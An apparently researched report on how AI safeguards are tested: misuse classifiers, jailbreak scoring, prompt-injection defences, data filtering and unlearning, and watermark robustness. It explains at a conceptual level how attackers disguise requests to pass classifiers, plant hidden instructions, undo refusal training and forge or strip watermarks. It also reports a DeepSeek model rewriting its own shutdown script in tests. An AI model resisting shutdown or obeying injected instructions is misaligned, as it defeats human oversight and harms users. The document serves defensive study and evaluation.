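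János Kramár and colleagues at Google reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. They designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs, and Google now uses probes against misuse in its Gemini models. Good results on short test questions are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a long document or a day's work by an agent.

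Google also lets businesses that build on Gemini adjust some of its filters, including those for harassment and sexual content, but not its protection against material that endangers children. Test results from Google's own app may not apply to these businesses' products, so an auditor has to check the settings in each one.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters than its earlier models. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter triggers, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, customers can choose to have Fable 5 refuse instead.

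Handing a request to another model inconveniences an honest user less than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer, often a good one. Anthropic can therefore tolerate more false positives. Someone planning an attack gets help only from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous and that has its own safeguards.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
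|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
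| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Much of security professionals' daily work falls into the second category. Anthropic says this work differs from crime in who does it and with whose permission, which a classifier usually can't determine from the request. These filters don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although other classifiers may. Fable 5 could therefore have strong "cyber safeguards" without being well protected against use in ordinary online fraud.

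Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls the range these requests fall in the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones usually score above 70. If the filter's threshold is 70, someone can get a request that would score 80 past it by disguising the request so that it scores 60. If the threshold is 40, the filter still blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

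At launch, Anthropic reported early data in which more than 95% of sessions ran without any handover. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, the rest would amount to up to 500,000. Most people would rarely notice the filters, but this average includes a few customers who met them constantly. Fable 5 at first handed over most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could hardly use it for work. The figure also predates a classifier that Anthropic added when it brought Fable 5 back at the start of July after a suspension. That classifier blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

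Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model. Anthropic said the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. To judge the change, a regulator would want to know how often the classifier triggered on the same attacks before and after it.

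### Who marks the test

In Anthropic's experiments, an AI model made most of the decisions about whether an attack had succeeded, by comparing the answer with a list of points that an unguarded model's answers usually contain. Sharma and colleagues found that some attackers scored well by getting very long answers, which touched on many of the points without giving much practical help. This marking probably overstated the danger of those answers, and it could understate the danger of a short answer that supplied the one detail someone needed.

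The company also decides which failures count as failures of the safeguard. One report in the 2025 trial looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that a programming error had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and it did not count the report as a defeat of the classifier. That makes sense for engineers measuring how good the classifier is, but a regulator would count it as a failure of the product because the material still reached the user.

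SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a similar disagreement over a hacker's claim to have broken the model soon after its launch. Anthropic has since proposed rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating adds up how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0.

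Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else had would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means a jailbreak's rating can fall just because competitors have released stronger models. An auditor who wants to know whether the safeguard has improved should record what the model did as well as the rating.

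A developer may also test one of its classifiers against another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rates its own conversations after each answer, noting the kind of harm and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. These figures measure how far the two agree, so harmful conversations that both miss do not lower the 78%, and one that only the self-assessment catches may count as a false positive. Having people label a random sample of conversations without seeing either result would give a better idea of what both miss. The sample would have to be very large because harmful conversations are rare.

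Despite these weaknesses, a company's own tests can produce results that cost it money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He said the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause did not withdraw existing products such as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had launched on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

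The pause is better evidence of good faith than a high catch rate, since it delayed products that Anthropic wanted to sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build "and how they test them". But Amodei announced the pause without saying what the standard was or how far short of it the classifiers fell. When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will need both numbers to tell whether the classifiers improved or Anthropic lowered the standard.

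### Defences against prompt injection

Prompt injection requires a different kind of protection because the user's own request is harmless. A filter for dangerous topics may not flag a hidden instruction for the agent to forward an invoice to a new address.

One defence is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed putting the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text from web pages and other tools. They trained a model on conversations in which a lower source contradicts a higher one, so that it learned to ignore the lower. The model became more resistant to attacks, including some that were not in its training, but it also refused some harmless requests. The model learns the ranking only through training, so a cleverly worded page can still get round it.

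Attackers' success rates vary widely with the task. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent used a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

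Treating repeated attempts as independent can be misleading. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 86% after only ten. They were still at 78.6% after 200, which suggests that every attempt failed in some test situations, while attackers succeeded quickly in others. Customers would learn more if developers published the results for each situation than they do from the average.

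Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection test from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's safety report for the two models, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to the model in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. However, the rate for the older Opus 4.6 was 0% in coding. This is more likely because Anthropic made the attacks harder than because the model got worse, but readers can't compare results across reports unless the developer reruns the old test on the new model.

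Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. An agent that only summarises email does not need permission to send any. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and acting on or communicating with the outside world. Auditors can easily check this because permissions appear in a product's settings. The rule is awkward for companies that sell personal assistants, since a useful assistant may need all three abilities.

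If an agent does need all three, the developer can have it ask the user before it does anything serious, such as sending a message or paying a bill. OpenAI reported in its *Operator System Card* (2025) that Operator, its early web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. This safeguard relies on users reading what they approve, and someone who gets thirty such requests a day may stop reading them.

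Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, took a stricter approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, keeps the user's commands apart from everything the agent reads. Suppose a user asks it to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send that colleague a confidential file:

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that looks up the address, fetches the file and sends it.
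2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a rule, for example that a confidential file may go only to people who already have permission to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes never reaches the model that plans the work. It might cause the second model to return the attacker's address, but the rule would then stop the file from being sent. This protection does not depend on a model detecting the attack, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

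CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. Many businesses might accept that drop for payments or confidential files, though perhaps not for booking a meeting room. Someone also has to write the rules, and a carelessly written rule can still allow a file to leak. CaMeL does not protect what the second model writes, so a sentence hidden in the notes could still make that model summarise them falsely.

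## Experiments in removing dangerous knowledge from models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so only the safeguards in the weights remain, and refusal training is easy to undo. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI rewarded a near-final version of the company's gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. The model still did well on general tests. A safeguard that withstands such training has to limit what the model knows. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out during training or remove it afterwards.

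### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some models read everything, and others read a collection without documents on subjects close to biological weapons. The experiment had five steps:

1. Software searched every document for terms typical of the subject. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* mentions about 6,000 terms and over 400 million documents. About 92% of the documents passed at once.
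2. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. In the last phase of training, a milder version had a classifier check these documents, dropped the ones it flagged and filled the gaps with ones it cleared.
3. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much practice as the unfiltered one.
4. The researchers tested the models on the removed subject and on ordinary knowledge.
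5. They retrained the models on the removed subject and watched how quickly the knowledge came back.

The screening added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Testing whether the models lacked the dangerous knowledge was harder, because someone who always picks the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four choices. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

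The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection that, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to produce. They think gathering such material could be the real obstacle. If so, filtering mostly hinders people who lack expertise and does little against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

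Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could read the source directly, which limits how much the model adds. The model may still help by explaining a paper the person can't follow. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested whether a large model that doesn't know a subject searches as well as one that does.

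A second defence, circuit breaking, partly fixed this weakness. It retrains a finished model so that text on the dangerous subject disrupts its internal activity. Models with both defences failed the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

### Unlearning and never learning

Circuit breaking is a form of unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

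The likely reason is that unlearning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence for this when they retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the models it had protected could again answer questions about biological threats. They could not have learned the answers from those articles, so the answers must have already been in the weights. Models trained without the dangerous documents still could not answer the questions.

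Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several methods in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their own method filters out medical documents, then uses some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle column measures how much less likely a model is to produce the correct answers to medical questions than a model trained without filtering, so a higher number means less medical knowledge.

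| Method | Ignorance of medicine before retraining | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Filtering single words and phrases | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with negative lessons during training | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

The unlearned model showed the least dangerous knowledge on release, but it regained that knowledge with only a fourteenth as much retraining as the model with negative lessons needed. A regulator who tested the models only as released would wrongly pick the unlearned model.

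Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The figures are also far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model can probably reach that point partly by picking up the articles' style and vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested for factual knowledge. A claim that a model "resists retraining" therefore means little unless the developer says what counted as recovery.

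### Results from developers and follow-up work

Anthropic tried filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The reduction is modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would survive retraining.

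One of their filters failed even though it used the classifier that had best separated harmful from harmless text in a trial. That classifier needed too much computing power to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck text that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, which it was meant to lower. This may be because the trial used AI-written text that was too different from real web pages. High accuracy in a trial therefore doesn't replace testing the model trained on the text the filter lets through.

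Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a news story about farming may contain one useful sentence on disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the medical words and phrases. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The fraction was about one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. They could still train the model to refuse medical questions, which matters because a model that doesn't recognise a subject might invent dangerous advice about it.

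OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full biology data, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model can still learn a fact when the number of documents containing it falls from a thousand to five hundred.

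OpenAI therefore relied on another argument for releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, simulating an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. The retrained model was weaker overall than OpenAI's o3, and other open models already came close to it in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that it fell short of the "High" danger level for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That was a reasonable basis for releasing this model, but it depended more on the model's limits than on any safeguard, so the same argument would not justify releasing a stronger model.

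Filtering also matters for specialised biology models, whose developers usually publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify an open release. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but left other predictions intact. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79. The sequences are easier to collect than weapons texts because they came from a public database.

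The loss also differed greatly between viruses. Most of the average loss in predicting mutations came from the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely worsened. A developer could truthfully report that its filter reduced the model's ability with viruses even if the filter had almost no effect on its ability with the virus that most worries a regulator.

### Skills that a filter can't separate

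Filtering works well on knowledge that consists of particular facts found in a small share of documents. It works less well on behaviour such as writing insults, which requires no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues retested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

Dangerous knowledge is even harder to remove in computer security, because attackers and customers want the same coding skill. A developer could remove articles about known attacks, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and fail. Removing the code as well would ruin the product. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may combine harmless material into a dangerous ability, for example by applying general optimisation methods to ordinary chemistry.

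Some researchers try to confine dual-use knowledge so that they can remove it later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), text on the dangerous subject changes only a reserved part of the model's weights, and the developer sets that part to zero after training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses several such parts, and its results closely matched those of data filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters. A company could give vetted scientists the complete model and publish the weights of the reduced one without training two models. It would still have to decide which text is dangerous, which remains difficult for code. For a model that is good at programming, the main decision is therefore whether to publish the weights at all.

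### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing training data for safety. IBM gave the subject a section, and Alibaba gave it between one and three sentences in its documentation for Qwen3. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not mention it. None of the developers reported training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported tests in which it retrained its own model to be harmful. The others may have done such work without reporting it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune for *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies avoid describing their training data because of competition and copyright.

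According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. A recent test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, supports separating the two. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. People who download a model get it without those filters.

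DeepSeek will also compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download, as OpenAI did in a similar comparison for gpt-oss. This is sensible for a single release, but if every company may publish a model slightly more capable than the current best, the permitted level of danger rises with each release. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and control, and that the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance them.

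Another reason to ask what a developer removed is that the same technique can suppress any information someone dislikes, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out. A published list of filtered subjects would let outsiders check for such suppression without revealing the documents.

### Checking a claim without the data

An auditor who has a model's weights can test whether the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of it. The Wikipedia result in *Deep Ignorance* suggests first retraining the model on harmless text, which takes little compute, to see whether the supposedly missing knowledge returns. If it does, the developer hid the knowledge rather than keeping it out. The auditor can then retrain the model on the dangerous subject, in a secure laboratory, and compare its progress with that of an unfiltered model of similar size and ability.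 Without that comparison, the model may seem ignorant only because it is weak. Neither test requires the training data, but the developer of a closed model would have to provide access to the weights.

The auditor can also ask to run the developer's filter on test documents, including translations and reworded texts. This shows what the filter catches, but not whether the developer used it on all of the model's training data.

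Cryptography may eventually help outsiders check what data a model was trained on. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe software that keeps a signed record of the data and the model's state at each training step, and reruns randomly chosen steps to catch cheating. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19%. An outsider with only the record and the finished weights can detect some undeclared data, such as test questions that the developer trained on. To catch a developer who falsely says it withheld a document, the outsider also needs open access to the training data, which most companies refuse. Since the record identifies exact text, it would not reveal that the model was trained on the same instructions in different words.

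*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would keep the data private. The developer commits to a fixed dataset and proves that the model was trained on it. An auditor could later ask, for example, how many documents contain two or more terms from a list, and get a provably correct answer without seeing any of the documents. But Casper and colleagues think such proofs currently require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data.

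## Laboratory and field tests of watermarks and origin records

Customers pay for realistic video, so keeping dangerous facts out of a model does not prevent fake videos of politicians. Developers instead mark what their products generate so that people can later find out where it came from. The mark can be a watermark in the content itself or a provenance record, which is a signed history attached to the file. Both work only if someone checks for them, so testing the generator alone covers only part of the safeguard.

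### Watermarks in text

Many text watermarks follow a design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score before it chooses the next one. (Strictly, it scores tokens.) The watermark changes those scores slightly:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding word to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
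3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green word.
4. The model chooses a word as usual, and the software makes a new split for the next one.

The bonus multiplies the odds of a green word by e^δ. If green and red words start out equally likely and δ is 2, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model picks a green word 88% of the time. Readers without the key don't notice the preference for green words because the lists keep changing.

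When the next word is almost certain, the bonus makes little difference. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a 99.9% chance. If "Obama" is on the red list, a bonus of 2 raises the combined chance of all other words from 0.1% to at most 0.7%. The sentence stays correct but carries almost no trace of the watermark. Detecting the watermark therefore takes more words in computer code, quotations and short factual answers than in fiction.

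The detector needs the key but not the model or the user's prompt. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green words (G) in a text of T words, and compares the count with the share expected by chance (γ):

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance variation. For a text of 200 words with 130 green ones, where chance would give half:

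z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high, so a service that checked 10 million of them a day would wrongly flag about 110.

The figure of one in 90,000 comes from a bell-curve approximation. If each word were a fair coin toss, the exact figure would be about one in 75,000. Real writing also repeats phrases, so a word that matches the watermark by chance can be counted several times. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that this kind of score produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. A company that quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore have measured it on a large collection of human writing.

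Detection also depends on the length of the text. If 65% of the words are green, as in the example, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a 50-word post scores only about 2.1, and a text needs about 180 words to pass a threshold of 4.

### SynthID and its trial on Gemini

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes SynthID, Google's watermark for Gemini. SynthID chooses each word through a knockout tournament. The model draws candidates according to its own probabilities, so a likely word may enter many times. In every round, a key and the preceding words determine each candidate's score, such as 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, ties are broken at random, and the last candidate left becomes the next word. A detector with the key averages the scores of the words in a text and checks whether the average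 is higher than expected by chance.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "coffee" or "tea", and a single match decides. Half of the matches are between the two different words, and a quarter have "coffee" as both candidates. If the key favours "coffee", it wins all of these, or 75% of matches. If the key favours "tea", "coffee" wins only the 25% where it is both candidates. Over many positions these average out to 50%, so each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. The green-list method's bonus, by contrast, makes unlikely words somewhat more common overall.

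Google tested how watermarking affects quality on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by about 0.02 percentage points at most, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that ordinary users did not find the watermarked answers worse. But most people never rate an answer, and ratings are unlikely to reflect small factual errors. The trial also did not measure how often Google could still detect the watermark after users had edited the answers.

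Later designs try to make watermarks easier to detect without a greater loss of quality. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) stacks several watermarks, each with its own key, and finds that weakening each layer can strengthen the combined watermark. This is likely because a strong first layer leaves the later ones little choice of words. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) varies the watermark's strength from word to word in models that also process images. This could matter for agents, because the words they produce may be commands.

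### Image watermarks and signed records

Many image watermarks use two neural networks, one that adds a faint pattern to the picture and one that detects it. During training, developers crop, compress and blur the marked pictures before detection, so the networks learn patterns that survive such changes. Other methods hide the pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts.

Provenance records work quite differently. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta and OpenAI. A record goes through four steps:

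1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes down what it did, for example that a certain model created the picture.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture data, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Another person's software checks the certificate against a list of trusted issuers, verifies the signature and computes the hash again.

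If someone changes the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hashes no longer match. Anyone can run this check with free software, whereas most watermark detectors need a key that only the company has. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. TechInformed, a technology news site, explains that C2PA makes tampering evident but doesn't stop people from removing the record. An invisible watermark in the picture can partly solve this by pointing software to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

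A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but the signer may be mistaken. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the photo-signing service for one of its cameras and revoked the certificates after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

### Removal and forgery in the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues report that relatively simple processing can remove, degrade or forge marks. For text, the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of rewording. If someone replaces half of the 200 words in the example, the new words are green only by chance, so the expected number of green words falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1. Nearly one unmarked text in 50 would score that high. A text four times as long, with half its words replaced, would still score 4.2. Real editing lowers the score further, because each changed word also changes the green list for the next word.

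For *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the team behind the green-list method had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked passages. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Watermarks are less likely to survive translation, which replaces nearly every word. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024), Zhiwei He and colleagues found that translation could reduce detection close to guessing, though a watermark designed for several languages did better. An essay could therefore keep its watermark through heavy editing, but a short product review or a translated post probably would not.

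Image watermarks usually survive compression and cropping because developers train them to, but they are less resistant to deliberate removal. In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the hidden watermarks with little visible damage. That result may not apply to commercial systems such as SynthID, but it is consistent with the proof that any watermark can be removed without loss of quality.

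Forging a watermark may be worse than removing one, because it can put the blame on an innocent person or company. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev spent less than $50 on queries to a watermarked model and learned enough about the watermark's hidden rules to imitate them. On average, more than 80% of their attempts at forgery and removal succeeded. Someone could use a forged watermark to make a threatening letter look like a chatbot's work or to dismiss a genuine document as AI-written.

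The one-in-90,000 figure does not cover forged watermarks, because it describes chance matches in texts that nobody has tampered with. A court or university should not treat a watermark alone as proof of who wrote something. A signed record is harder to forge, because the forger needs the signer's private key or a fault in the signing device.

### Detecting content that has no mark

Detectors for unmarked content are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI work. Their accuracy can fall when a new generator appears or when human writing differs from the training examples. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven text detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays people had written for an English-language exam as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but US regulators have since disciplined a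 seller for exaggerating its detector's accuracy, so a buyer should ask for tests on writing by people like its own users.

YouTube introduced a detector of this kind in May 2026. Creators can remove a label based only on the detector's result, but not one based on more reliable evidence. This distinction is sensible, though it also helps dishonest creators. Most platforms offer less recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for people whose own work is wrongly labelled as AI.

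### What happens to marked files online

Laboratory tests assume that the generator adds a mark and that someone checks for it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) surveyed 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. The survey predates August 2026, when legal duties to mark content began to apply in Europe and California.

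Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from ten generators and checked for labels after 24 hours (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The table shows the share of files each platform labelled.

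| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram seems to have improved a great deal, although the two tests used different generators. The September samples are very small. YouTube's five out of eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, so it can't show whether YouTube got better or worse. All 17 files also came from one prompt, for a person walking down a street.

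Using free tools, Rijsbosch and colleagues could find a machine-readable mark in 15 of the 17 files. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA records, but TikTok failed to label both OpenAI files and YouTube failed to label a Grok video, even though all three came from generators that attach such records. Google's Gemini was the only generator whose files were labelled on every platform.

Generators cause some of the failures. In March, Meta's AI tool marked its images with an older kind of metadata instead of a C2PA record. According to IPTC, the standards body behind that metadata, Instagram recognised some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta owns Instagram, so a test of Meta's generator there would have missed the problem.

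Platforms also remove origin records. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files back from the platforms, most of the original records were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own label. A video downloaded from one platform and posted on another may therefore carry less evidence of its origin than the original upload did.

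Content posted by the public is harder to recognise than a researcher's untouched file. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 of them by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches on subjects such as war, floods and politicians. The researchers identified 43 deepfakes among the 400, and 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's label. Uploaders of the unlabelled deepfakes may have removed the marks or used generators that add none. The true share of deepfakes with labels could be lower, since the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. Five of the posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI carried an AI label.

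Viewers may also miss a label that a platform has applied, because about 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose a generator marks 90% of its files, 80% of the marks survive until upload, the platform labels 80% of those files, and 70% of the labels are in plain view. Viewers would then see a label on about 40% of the generator's files (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7), although each company could report a respectable figure for its own part.

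Even a visible label may do little to protect viewers. The video that copied an actress's face to sell skincare had one, and thousands of people still bought the product. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels helped people recognise AI content but could also make unlabelled misleading content more believable. If two-thirds of deepfakes have no label, that second effect could be substantial.

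### What the law requires

Companies once had little reason to mark their output. In 2024, OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT, reportedly in part because it might lead people to use ChatGPT less (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *AI Watermarking*, 2026). Several governments now require AI output to be marked.

| Place | Companies that make generators | Platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
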